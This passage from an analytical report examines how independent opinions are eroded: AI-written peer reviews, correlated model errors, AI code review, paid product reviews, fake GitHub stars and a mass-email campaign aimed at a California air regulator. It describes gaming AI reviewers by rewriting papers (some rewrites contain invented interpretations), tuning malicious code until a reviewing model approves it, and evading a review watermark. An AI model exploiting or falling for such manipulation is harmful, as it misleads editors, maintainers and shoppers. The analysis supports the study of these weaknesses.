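ORCID is also spreading as a way to tell apart researchers with the same name. Post (2026), in *New ORCID iD based author representation*, asked authors in language research to create an ORCID number and link it to their OpenReview profile so that the field's online library could distinguish them. The same links would make it easier to check reviewers' papers later.

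Lloyd wrote in April 2026 that "relatively little has changed to date" at journals and that most editorial systems still accept a personal email address as proof of identity. STM cannot compel anyone to adopt its framework. In *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, Northover, who works on the framework for STM, calls its proposals ideas for discussion and leaves publishers to decide whether to adopt them.

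Part of the reluctance comes from concern for honest people who would fail the checks. Shah and colleagues found that a surprising number of suitable reviewers have no institutional address, and others strongly prefer not to use theirs. In a comment on Retraction Watch's article, a retired scientist asked how such rules would affect a reviewer who had lost a university address. Lloyd warns that unaffiliated and early-career researchers need equally good ways to prove who they are, or publishers will replace "an integrity problem with an exclusion problem".

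OpenReview lets people register as independent researchers, but they may have to wait for a profile. ECCV's *How to Complete Your OpenReview Profile* states that every author at the 2026 computer vision conference must have a profile before anyone can add them to a paper. An independent researcher who signs up with a Gmail address ten days before the deadline may therefore miss it, while an impostor with a university alias can start the same day.

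## Peer reviews written by the same AI model

The impostors at OpenReview each used someone else's name. Reviews can also lose their independence when every reviewer is a real, separate expert, if several of them ask an AI model to judge the paper and submit its answer as their own. In the earlier example, three independent reviewers who each back a bad paper 20% of the time give it a majority about 10% of the time. If two of them instead submit the verdict of one model that also backs bad papers 20% of the time, and the model always gives the same verdict on the same paper, their two reports form a majority and the figure rises to 20%, the same as with a single reviewer.

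### AI-written reviews at ICLR and ICML

ICLR, one of the largest AI conferences, publishes its reviews, so outsiders can study them. In November 2025 Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its detector on the reviews for the 2026 conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and more than half as having some AI involvement.

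To estimate the error rate, Emi also ran the detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which people wrote before ChatGPT was released. It labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 heavily AI-edited. In an outside test, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram's detector caught 98.3% of fully AI-generated reviews and flagged no purely human ones. But the detector also labelled as AI 3.1% of the reviews that people had written and only polished with a model, which ICLR allowed. Saha and colleagues therefore warn that the 21% may be too high.

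Polishing can explain only a small part of it. Even if people had written all of the roughly 76,000 reviews and had a model polish every one, an error rate of 3.1% would produce about 2,400 false labels. A bigger uncertainty is how many reviewers gave the model their main points and let it write the rest, since the judgement in those reviews is partly theirs. Emi found that scores rose with the amount of AI in a review, and concluded that reviewers were handing over the judgement as well as the writing. Another possible explanation for the higher scores is that lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use a model.

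If the fully AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about one in five papers with four reviews had at least two such reviews. The detector's labels show how much AI was used in a review but not which model was used.

ICLR's organisers ran two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. They did not want to punish reviewers whose judgements were sound, so they asked the chairs to treat a flag as one sign of low quality among others.

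ICML was stricter and banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models. It let the rest use them to understand papers and polish reviews, and nobody who strongly preferred this second policy had to work under the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that 506 reviewers still broke the ban in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were the designated reviewers for papers submitted to the same conference, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them.

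ICML hid a watermark in the submitted papers. If someone gave the file to a model, the watermark tended to leave a recognisable trace in the review. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers estimated a one in 10,000 chance of even one false flag. They acknowledge that the method was easy to get around and that reviewers could have read about it during most of the review period. It probably caught only careless copying by people who had promised not to use a model, so the 1% is a poor measure of how many reviewers used one.

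### Similar reviews are not necessarily wrong together

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that today's AI systems should not write reviews, partly because their reviews are too alike. They picked 60 ICLR papers at random, had AI agents review them, and compared the results with the conference's human reviews. They measured similarity with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts making similar points in similar language get similar lists. On this measure, where 1 is the maximum, pairs of human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.811 and pairs of AI reviews averaged 0.882.

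The AI agents also repeated questions across papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in ICLR's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. AI-generated reviews differed much less from the others among those ICLR had actually received. Baumann and colleagues found that the average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest.

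The similarity between two reviews doesn't show whether the reviewers made the same errors. Two careful reviewers will write similar criticisms if an experiment lacks a control group, and a common writing style makes their reviews more similar still. Two reviews can also differ in every sentence even though both reviewers missed the same broken proof, and comparing the texts won't reveal what both left out. Shared errors are also hard to measure directly, because there is no agreed list of which papers are good.

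Scores are slightly better evidence than wording. The AI agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The agents may share a bias, or they may agree about something real that people miss. Human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than the scores in AI-generated reviews did, but the area chairs knew which reviews the detectors had flagged and may have discounted them.

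Baumann and colleagues' most worrying result is that having a model rewrite a paper, without adding any experiments, raised its AI scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The average covers three reviewing models and several versions of the instructions, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Some of the rewritten papers may have been clearer, but others contained invented interpretations of the results. An author who finds wording that one model scores highly can gain from every reviewer who relies on that model, or on one that scores papers similarly, without the false accounts or accomplices once needed to persuade several reviewers at once.

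### Three AI reviewers of the same paper

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared individual criticisms instead of whole texts. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the others from agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

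The researchers then used another model to compare each criticism by one reviewer with each criticism by another, and to check whether both made the same point about the same part of the paper. For two AI reviewers, 21% of these pairs matched, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Part of this gap comes from the length of the lists. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and averaged about four, while the human reviewers averaged about nine. Two reviewers with two criticisms in common match in two of 16 pairs if each lists four, but in only two of 81 if each lists nine. Even so, the percentages imply that two AI reviewers shared about three of their four criticisms, while two human reviewers shared two or three of their nine.

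The scientists noticed the overlap themselves, and in 28 comments they complained that the three AI reviewers were redundant. They also described mistakes that all the models tended to make. In 54 comments they objected that an AI reviewer did not know the field's norms. For example, one reviewer faulted particle physicists for not publishing technical details that research teams at CERN, the European physics laboratory, customarily keep internal. In 37 others, they pointed out that an AI reviewer had said something was missing from a paper when it was there. These comments show that the models share weaknesses, but not how often all three made the same mistake about the same paper.

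A single AI reviewer reduced the panel's variety only slightly, because its criticisms matched a person's in only about 5% of pairs. Replacing all the human reviewers with AI would reduce it more. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the points a human reviewer had picked out in a paper, but they made the same criticism in only 46% of cases.

### When two models are both wrong

Questions with known answers allow a more direct test. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on a leaderboard run by Stanford University, this happened about 60% of the time. Random choice among each question's three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per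 question, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

However, two people who both got a question wrong would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than the one-third expected from random choice, because question writers include tempting wrong answers. The 60% shows that models' mistakes are far from random, but it doesn't show that models are more alike than people.

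Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested whether voting can overcome shared mistakes. They put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, although the best model alone was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. (A few of the hardest questions were unfair, for example because they concerned a document that the models had not seen.)

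Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, so the vote was a clear improvement for anyone who didn't know in advance which model was best. But if models that accurate had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

Newer models are more accurate, but the mistakes they still make are strongly correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were right about 92% of the time on average. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the effective-number formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

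A panel with a higher effective number can be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with five weaker ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 because strong and weak models made different mistakes. The combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

### A paper with four reviewers

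The same formula gives a rough estimate of how AI-written reviews could affect a panel of four. Suppose errors correlate at 0.2 between two people or between a person and a model, at 0.56 between two different models, and at 0.8 between two reviews from the same model. If two people and two different models each write one review, one of the six pairs correlates at 0.56 and the other five at 0.2. The average is 0.26, so the panel is equivalent to 4/(1 + 3 × 0.26), or about 2.2 independent reviewers.

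| AI-written reviews out of four | Effective reviewers, different models | Effective reviewers, same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Only the 0.56 was measured, and it describes models comparing two answers, which is a different task from reviewing a paper. The calculation also treats people and models as equally accurate. Still, the result fits what the scientists saw in the Nature-family reviews. The panel starts to lose independent opinions with the second AI-written review, because the first has no other to duplicate. An area chair who doesn't know which reviews a model wrote will count four opinions in every row.

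### What AI reviews can add

Human reviewers also disagree a great deal. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Baumann and colleagues reply that people's errors are scattered and partly cancel out, whereas errors that models share do not. This argument works well for random disagreement but less well for biases that people share, since reviewers with the same training may all undervalue the same kind of paper. On the sentence-comparison tasks described earlier, Kohli estimated that human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes and the nine models 2.2 to 2.5, so people were more independent than the models but not fully independent.

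AI reviewers also find real problems. In the Nature-family study, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms covered points that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged about 82% of those criticisms to be correct. They rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. However, each of the three AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers did.

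The largest live trial took place at AAAI's 2026 conference, where each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one AI review in addition to its human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system checked matters such as correctness and significance separately, then wrote and revised its review, and cost less than a dollar per paper. In a test on 783 papers with errors added, it found 64% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt.

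In the organisers' optional survey, which received 5,834 responses, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. Among reviewers and the senior researchers overseeing them, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. Authors liked the AI reviews more than reviewers did, and may partly have been rating how useful the advice was rather than how sound the judgement was.

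AAAI's design avoided most of the problem with independence. Each paper got only one AI review, which was clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and did not replace a human reviewer. A chair could treat it as a list of possible faults to check. At ICLR, by contrast, AI-written reviews carried a person's name and a score.

Using different models helps to some extent. The panel of 21 judges in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual judge, even though the judges' errors were correlated. The choice of model can matter as much as the number of models. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers and found that the share of errors detected differed by about 50 percentage points among three leading models given the same prompt. A second model may therefore help simply because it is a better reviewer.

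### Code review by AI agents

The same question arises when AI agents review code, often code that another agent wrote. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

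Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be chance, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer as much as from a different one. The two models also missed many of the same errors. If they had missed them independently, the mixed pair would have found about 64%. On the code alone, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 when reviewing its own work. These results are tentative because a program decided which errors each review had found, Song did not check it by hand, and there were only ten pieces of code.

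Suppose three developers each have an agent review a pull request, and all three agents run on the same model. The maintainer sees approvals from three real people with good records, but together these approvals amount to little more than one, and neither vouching nor an identity check would reveal this. If contributor provenance recorded which model had reviewed the code, the maintainer could count approvals from the same model once. A saboteur might also test a malicious change on a popular model in private and revise it until the model approves before submitting it. Running tests gives the maintainer evidence that does not depend on the reviewing model's judgement, unless that model also wrote the tests.

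## Customer reviews and star ratings

Shoppers can rarely test a product such as a kettle before they buy it, whereas a maintainer who doubts a code review can run the code. Shoppers therefore rely on ratings from strangers who say they have used the product. One operator may run many of the accounts that post these ratings, or may pay reviewers for their opinions.

### From ratings to a decision

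Shopping sites usually show a product's average rating and the number of people who rated it. They often rank search results partly by ratings and sales. A simple average gives every account equal weight, as do some directories where AI agents rate each other.

If a product has n honest reviews with an average of a stars, an operator needs n × (t − a)/(5 − t) false five-star reviews to raise the average to t. For a product with 100 honest reviews averaging 3.8, that means 20 false reviews to reach 4.0 and 140 to reach 4.5.

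| Target average | False reviews needed with 50 honest ones | With 5,000 honest ones | False share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 4.3 | 36 | 3,572 | 42% |
| 4.5 | 70 | 7,000 | 58% |
| 4.8 | 250 | 25,000 | 83% |

One person could write 36 fake five-star reviews in a weekend. Those reviews would raise the average rating of a product with 5,000 honest reviews only from 3.80 to 3.81. Promoting a new product this way takes much less effort because it has few honest reviews.

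Sites can make the ratings of products with few reviews harder to manipulate by pulling averages towards a typical value. If a site adds 50 imaginary ratings of 4.0 to every product, the operator needs 58 false reviews instead of 36 to raise the average to 4.3 for the product with few reviews, and 3,593 instead of 3,572 for the product with many. Amazon says that it does not use a simple average, but it does not publish its formula.

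A large number of reviews can also make shoppers too confident, because more reviews reduce random error but not the bias from a given share of false ones. If honest ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, chance typically shifts the average by about 0.17 stars with 50 ratings and 0.017 with 5,000. But if a tenth of the reviews are false five-star ones, they raise the average from an honest 3.8 to 3.92 in both cases.

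Damaging a rival takes fewer reviews. A product with 50 reviews and an average of 4.3 falls to 3.8 after only nine one-star reviews.

### Hotels on Expedia and TripAdvisor

If false reviews are common because they are easy to post, making them harder to post should reduce them. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) tested this in *Promotional Reviews* by comparing two travel sites. Anybody could post a false hotel review on TripAdvisor in a few minutes, whereas Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked through the site.

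The two sites attract different travellers, so a gap between them would prove little by itself. The researchers asked whether the gap was wider for hotels with more to gain from cheating. They expected the largest gains for independent hotels whose owners had no other hotels. Chain hotels gain less because travellers already know the brand, and an owner with many hotels has more to lose from a scandal.

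Mayzlin and colleagues found that hotels with the most to gain from fake reviews had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than other hotels did, and that their neighbours had more one- and two-star reviews. The estimated effects were modest. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven extra positive reviews, and a hotel next door to one had about six extra negative reviews.

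The finding about neighbouring hotels is stronger evidence of fake reviews than the finding about small independent hotels' own good reviews. Small independent hotels might really appeal to the kind of guest who writes on TripAdvisor. It is harder to explain why honest guests would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, and why that dislike would appear mostly on one site.

The study did not identify any particular review as false. It measured differences between hotels, so it would miss any cheating that all hotels did equally, and it does not show that Expedia had no false reviews. The booking rule also prevented genuine guests who had booked elsewhere from posting reviews. Requiring a purchase is a much weaker obstacle to false reviews when the product is a ten-dollar phone cable instead of an expensive hotel room, or when someone else pays for it.

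### Real buyers on Amazon

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied large private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited paid reviewers. The researchers collected the sellers' offers by hand, then tracked the products' ratings, reviews, sales ranks, advertising and prices.

A recruit bought the product at full price and posted a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the recruit through PayPal. Most sellers offered only the refund, but some added a commission, averaging about $6. The seller kept the proceeds of the sale, so the real cost was the product, the postage and Amazon's fees. If those came to $12 for a $25 kettle, 36 reviews would cost about $430, and 3,572 would cost about $43,000.

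Sellers bought reviews for a wide range of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. The products' average ratings and numbers of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. The researchers used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy to test whether the reviews themselves caused extra sales, since they might have been part of a wider marketing push. They concluded that the manipulation had a large effect on sales.

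After sellers stopped buying reviews, their average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, particularly for new products. Many real customers had evidently been disappointed. Some economists might defend buying reviews as a form of advertising, since even a good new product struggles to get its first ones, but this evidence is mostly against that view.

Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews of these products, but it took more than 100 days on average, and by then the seller had already made the extra sales. Other sites filter reviews sooner. In an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the same researchers reported that Yelp's software filters out about 16% of its reviews.

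These reviewers were separate people with real accounts who had bought the kettle, so a "verified purchase" label would have been true. But their endorsements were not independent. The refund depended on five stars whether the kettle worked or leaked, so their ratings added no evidence about its quality. Checking that reviewers are real people cannot solve this problem, because real people can sell their opinions, just as they can accept money to hold an identity for somebody else.

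The market for paid reviews has continued since capable language models arrived. In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) describes sellers still using Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews, alongside websites that coordinate people or bots. If writing had been the main expense, cheap machine-written text should have made most paid reviewers unnecessary. They may still be useful because they have accounts with histories, delivery addresses and payment cards.

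### Can anyone recognise a generated review?

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues showed 288 British adults 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 reviews written by OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers had told the model to vary the length, use casual language and make occasional spelling mistakes. Participants judged 50.8% of the reviews correctly, about the same as chance. They mistook 64% of the generated reviews for real ones, and their confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy.

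Seven language models did no better, with accuracies between 35.6% and 50%. Together they recognised only about 9% of the generated reviews. One model, Grok-3, labelled every review as real.

People spotted generated reviews more easily when the rating was high, but they also mistook real five-star reviews for fakes more often. This suspicion of praise means people are more likely to believe false criticism, which is useful to an operator who wants to harm a competitor.

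The experiment was small and used models from early 2025. It also tested general-purpose chatbots, while a platform can train software specifically for this task. Meng and colleagues cite earlier research in which a specially trained program did well, but also research suggesting that such programs may fail on text from an unfamiliar model. A platform can also check much more than the text, including when the account was opened, the account's other reviews and the card used to pay for the order.

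The results undermine some common advice. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer regulator, tells shoppers in *Fake and misleading reviews* to be wary of reviews that seem too slick, but an operator can ask the AI to include typing errors, as Meng and colleagues did.

The CMA also advises shoppers to look at three- and four-star reviews because they are unlikely to be fake. Fakers have little reason to post them, since no number of four-star reviews can lift a product's average from 3.8 to 4.3. But an operator could mix four- and five-star reviews equally. For the product with 50 honest reviews, this would take 125 fake reviews instead of 36 all five-star ones. Writing the extra reviews by hand would be a lot of work, but an operator with a language model would have very little to do.

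### How many reviews are false?

Estimates of the share of online reviews that are fake vary widely. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government study that estimated at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms were fake. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority quotes an estimate of up to 50% from the company Truth Engine. Neither figure measures how many of the fake reviews came from a language model.

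Software that detects AI-written text could estimate how many reviews a model wrote. As with the reviews at ICLR, it could not show whose judgement they express, because an honest customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a complaint and a paid reviewer may write without AI.

Platforms publish the number of reviews they remove. Trustpilot (2026) says it removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, and NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) reports the company's estimate that more than one in ten of the reviews it received were fake. Both figures come from the company and cover only what it caught. Removals could rise because of more fraud, better detection or a stricter policy, and some of the removed reviews may have been honest.

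Outsiders can at least check how many reviews disappear. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study of 2.7 million reviews. Reviews that named staff disappeared at almost exactly the same rate as the others, even though Google had introduced a rule about them in April. The 1.95% figure is a poor guide to how much fraud there is, because the study had no data on Google's reasons for removing reviews and a week is short compared with the 100 days Amazon once took to remove reviews.

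Some alleged fraud remains crude. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General sues Illinois-based home services broker for deceiving homeowners* (2026) describes a reviewer called "Lance Smith" who gave dozens of five-star reviews to electrical contractors. Few homeowners need dozens of electricians, so anyone who checked the account's other reviews would have had reason to doubt them. An AI agent could give each contractor a different reviewer with a plausible past. This is a prediction, and the published evidence about AI's effect on review fraud is much stronger for writing reviews than for running accounts.

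### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

GitHub's stars are easier to study because the site makes its activity public. Users star a project to bookmark it or show appreciation, and many developers consider the number of stars when choosing software. Merchants sell stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100.

Hao He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, built a program called StarScout to find fake stars. It looked for throwaway accounts that had starred one project, taken at most one other action on that project the same day, and then become inactive. It also looked for lockstep starring, in which a group of at least 50 accounts starred at least ten projects, and each project got stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. Merchants find lockstep starring hard to avoid because they reuse accounts and promise delivery by a certain date.

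Fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal, and those projects have done nothing wrong. StarScout therefore kept a project only if, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 suspected stars and these made up more than half of that month's total. Suspected stars also had to exceed 10% of all the stars the project had ever received.

StarScout detected six million suspected fake stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. After filtering, 3.8 million remained, given by about 301,000 accounts to 18,617 projects. Suspected fake stars made up no more than about 1% of all stars in any month, but buyers were concentrated among fast-rising projects. In July 2024, one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars had apparently bought some.

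Outsiders cannot check whether a particular star is fake, so the researchers tested StarScout indirectly. It found 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the projects it had flagged were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This strongly supports StarScout's findings, although GitHub may have removed some of the projects for piracy or malware rather than for fake stars. Many had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably traps for people who downloaded them.

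Bought stars attracted little real attention. A 1% increase in a project's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month, about five times as much. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative. The fake stars themselves may not be the cause, since people who buy stars may also be worse at running projects.

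Buying popularity on GitHub fails to attract real users, but this is reassuring only in the case of honest developers tempted to try it. Someone spreading malware needs only a few victims before GitHub deletes the project, and 84% of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days.

Clicking a button doesn't require a language model, and He and colleagues do not attribute the stars to AI agents. But they found that the suspected accounts rarely opened pull requests or commented, which are harder to fake than a star. An agent like the one behind Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests could produce that activity. A merchant could also avoid the lockstep pattern by delivering stars over a year, though buyers would wait longer.

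### Consumer law in the United States and Britain

Legal penalties can make false reviews expensive even when they are cheap to create. A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect on 21 October 2024 prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist, never used the product or misrepresent their experience, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). The rule also bans payments that depend on whether a review is positive or negative, as the Amazon sellers' refunds did. It covers AI-generated reviews and star ratings without text, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026).

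The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation. If each review counted separately, the penalty for the kettle's 36 false reviews could reach $1.9 million. In theory, even a small chance of being caught would make the expected penalty larger than the gain.

Enforcement has been slow. The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, but by then it had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, against Growth Cave (DLA Piper, 2025). In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, of using reviews by its own staff and giving customers free products or discounts for five-star reviews. The FTC also alleged that the company passed off social media profiles run by bots as real users. TruHeight and its two principals settled for a $4 million judgment, of which they have to pay $750,000 because they cannot afford the rest.

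In May 2026 the US government and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, the broker in the "Lance Smith" case. The Department of Justice alleges that it created more than 15,000 false business profiles on Google. The FTC says the company posted invented five-star reviews to dilute real one-star complaints. Three such reviews for each one-star complaint are enough to keep the average at 4.0.

The FTC has been more cautious about the companies that supply the AI. In 2024 it banned Rytr, a writing assistant, from offering a tool that generated customer reviews. It later set that order aside because, according to LexBlog, the complaint did not meet the legal requirements and the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. There is a case for the reversal, since an honest customer could use the same tool, but it leaves regulators to pursue one seller at a time.

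Britain's ban on fake reviews, which took effect on 6 April 2025, also requires businesses that publish reviews to act to prevent fake ones, even if other people write them, according to Cripps' *Fake reviews* (2026). Sites are well placed to do this because they can see account and payment records that shoppers cannot. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover without going to court. It checked more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54, 90% of which made changes.

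In March 2026 the CMA opened its first investigations of reviews under the new law. It is examining whether Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists hid one-star reviews, asked staff for positive reviews, inflated ratings or gave undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews. None of these practices requires an invented person or an AI agent. The CMA has not concluded that any of the five companies broke the law. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) confirmed in October that all five cases were still open.

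Under consumer law, investigators can start with the business that the reviews promote and may not need to identify every account, which is an advantage over searching for sock puppets. This works less well for false one-star reviews, because a hotel that suddenly receives many of them may have several competitors nearby, and the reviews do not show which one, if any, was responsible.

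## The flood of emails to a California air regulator

Regulators also rely on the opinions of strangers. Before a US agency adopts a rule, it usually publishes a draft and invites anyone to comment. A comment may tell the agency something it didn't know, such as what a new heater costs to install, or it may only show that somebody cares about the outcome. Twenty thousand comments seem to show that many people care, but they are much weaker evidence of that if one operator sent them in other people's names.

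The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit smog-forming nitrogen oxides. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* explains that the rules set targets for manufacturers to raise electric heat pumps to 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, with a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance sold. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives. Households could still have bought gas heaters, although opponents often described the rules as a ban.

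The board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an item. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. On 6 June the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. It chose to consider alternatives, as Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reported at the time.

### Who sent the emails

In an investigation that Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, the Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick. The company helps clients get people to write to officials and advertises its platform as AI-powered. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired it. Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the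 campaign.

Klink had openly acknowledged his part in the campaign, presenting it as a success story in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4% of them wrote, or fewer if some people wrote more than once. A searchable database built by groups that supported the rules, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, names a second firm, Swing Strategies, that submitted comments in bulk.

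District staff noticed oddities in the emails. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address. This proves little, because a service that sends mail for its users may well use one address for all of them.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026), by an observer who watched the meeting online, reports that many members mentioned concerned citizens when explaining their votes. But the members had other reasons to think the rules were unpopular. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and by Klink's count almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any ban or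 penalty on gas appliances. Two changed votes would have given the rules a majority, so the emails could have decided the outcome, but nobody has shown that they did.

### Five replies from 172 people

The district's cybersecurity staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments and asked whether they had sent or authorised them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their comments and three said they knew nothing about them.

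Three denials are strong evidence that at least some comments were unauthorised. One person might forget clicking a button on a website, but it is less likely that all three forgot.

The replies don't give a reliable rate. Three out of five is 60%, but even if the five were a random sample of the commenters, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, because they chose to reply. People whose names had been misused had a reason to answer, and no reply could come from an invented person with a dead email address.

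| Unauthorised share of the 172 comments | Reply rate needed among people who had not written | Reply rate needed among people who had |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 12% |

None of these reply rates is absurd. If the five people who replied told the truth, and nothing is assumed about the 167 who didn't reply, the check shows only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 comments were unauthorised.

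A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, separately reached four people on the list. All four said they had not sent the emails, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article. That brings the total to seven denials out of nine, but the second check also missed everyone who didn't answer, and the campaigner had taken a side on the rules.

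### What AI did, and what has emerged since

Nobody has shown that AI wrote any of the 20,000 emails. Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick did not use its AI tools in this campaign. The company also denies sending any email without consent. It says its AI normally helps real people personalise their messages, for example by asking how a tax increase would affect their budget and drafting an email from the answer. The company also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign.

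Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that district staff examined the emails' language patterns and metadata and found them suspect, but did not conclude that AI had generated them. Even so, "20,000 AI-generated comments" has become the usual description, used for example in the Sierra Club's press release *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). (Astroturfing means disguising an organised campaign as a spontaneous one by ordinary people.) There is far better evidence that a paid campaign produced the emails than that AI wrote them.

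The press release said that 22 state and local officials had asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate. Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun by March 2026, and none seems to have been announced since. So the main questions remain open, including how many of the people named had agreed.

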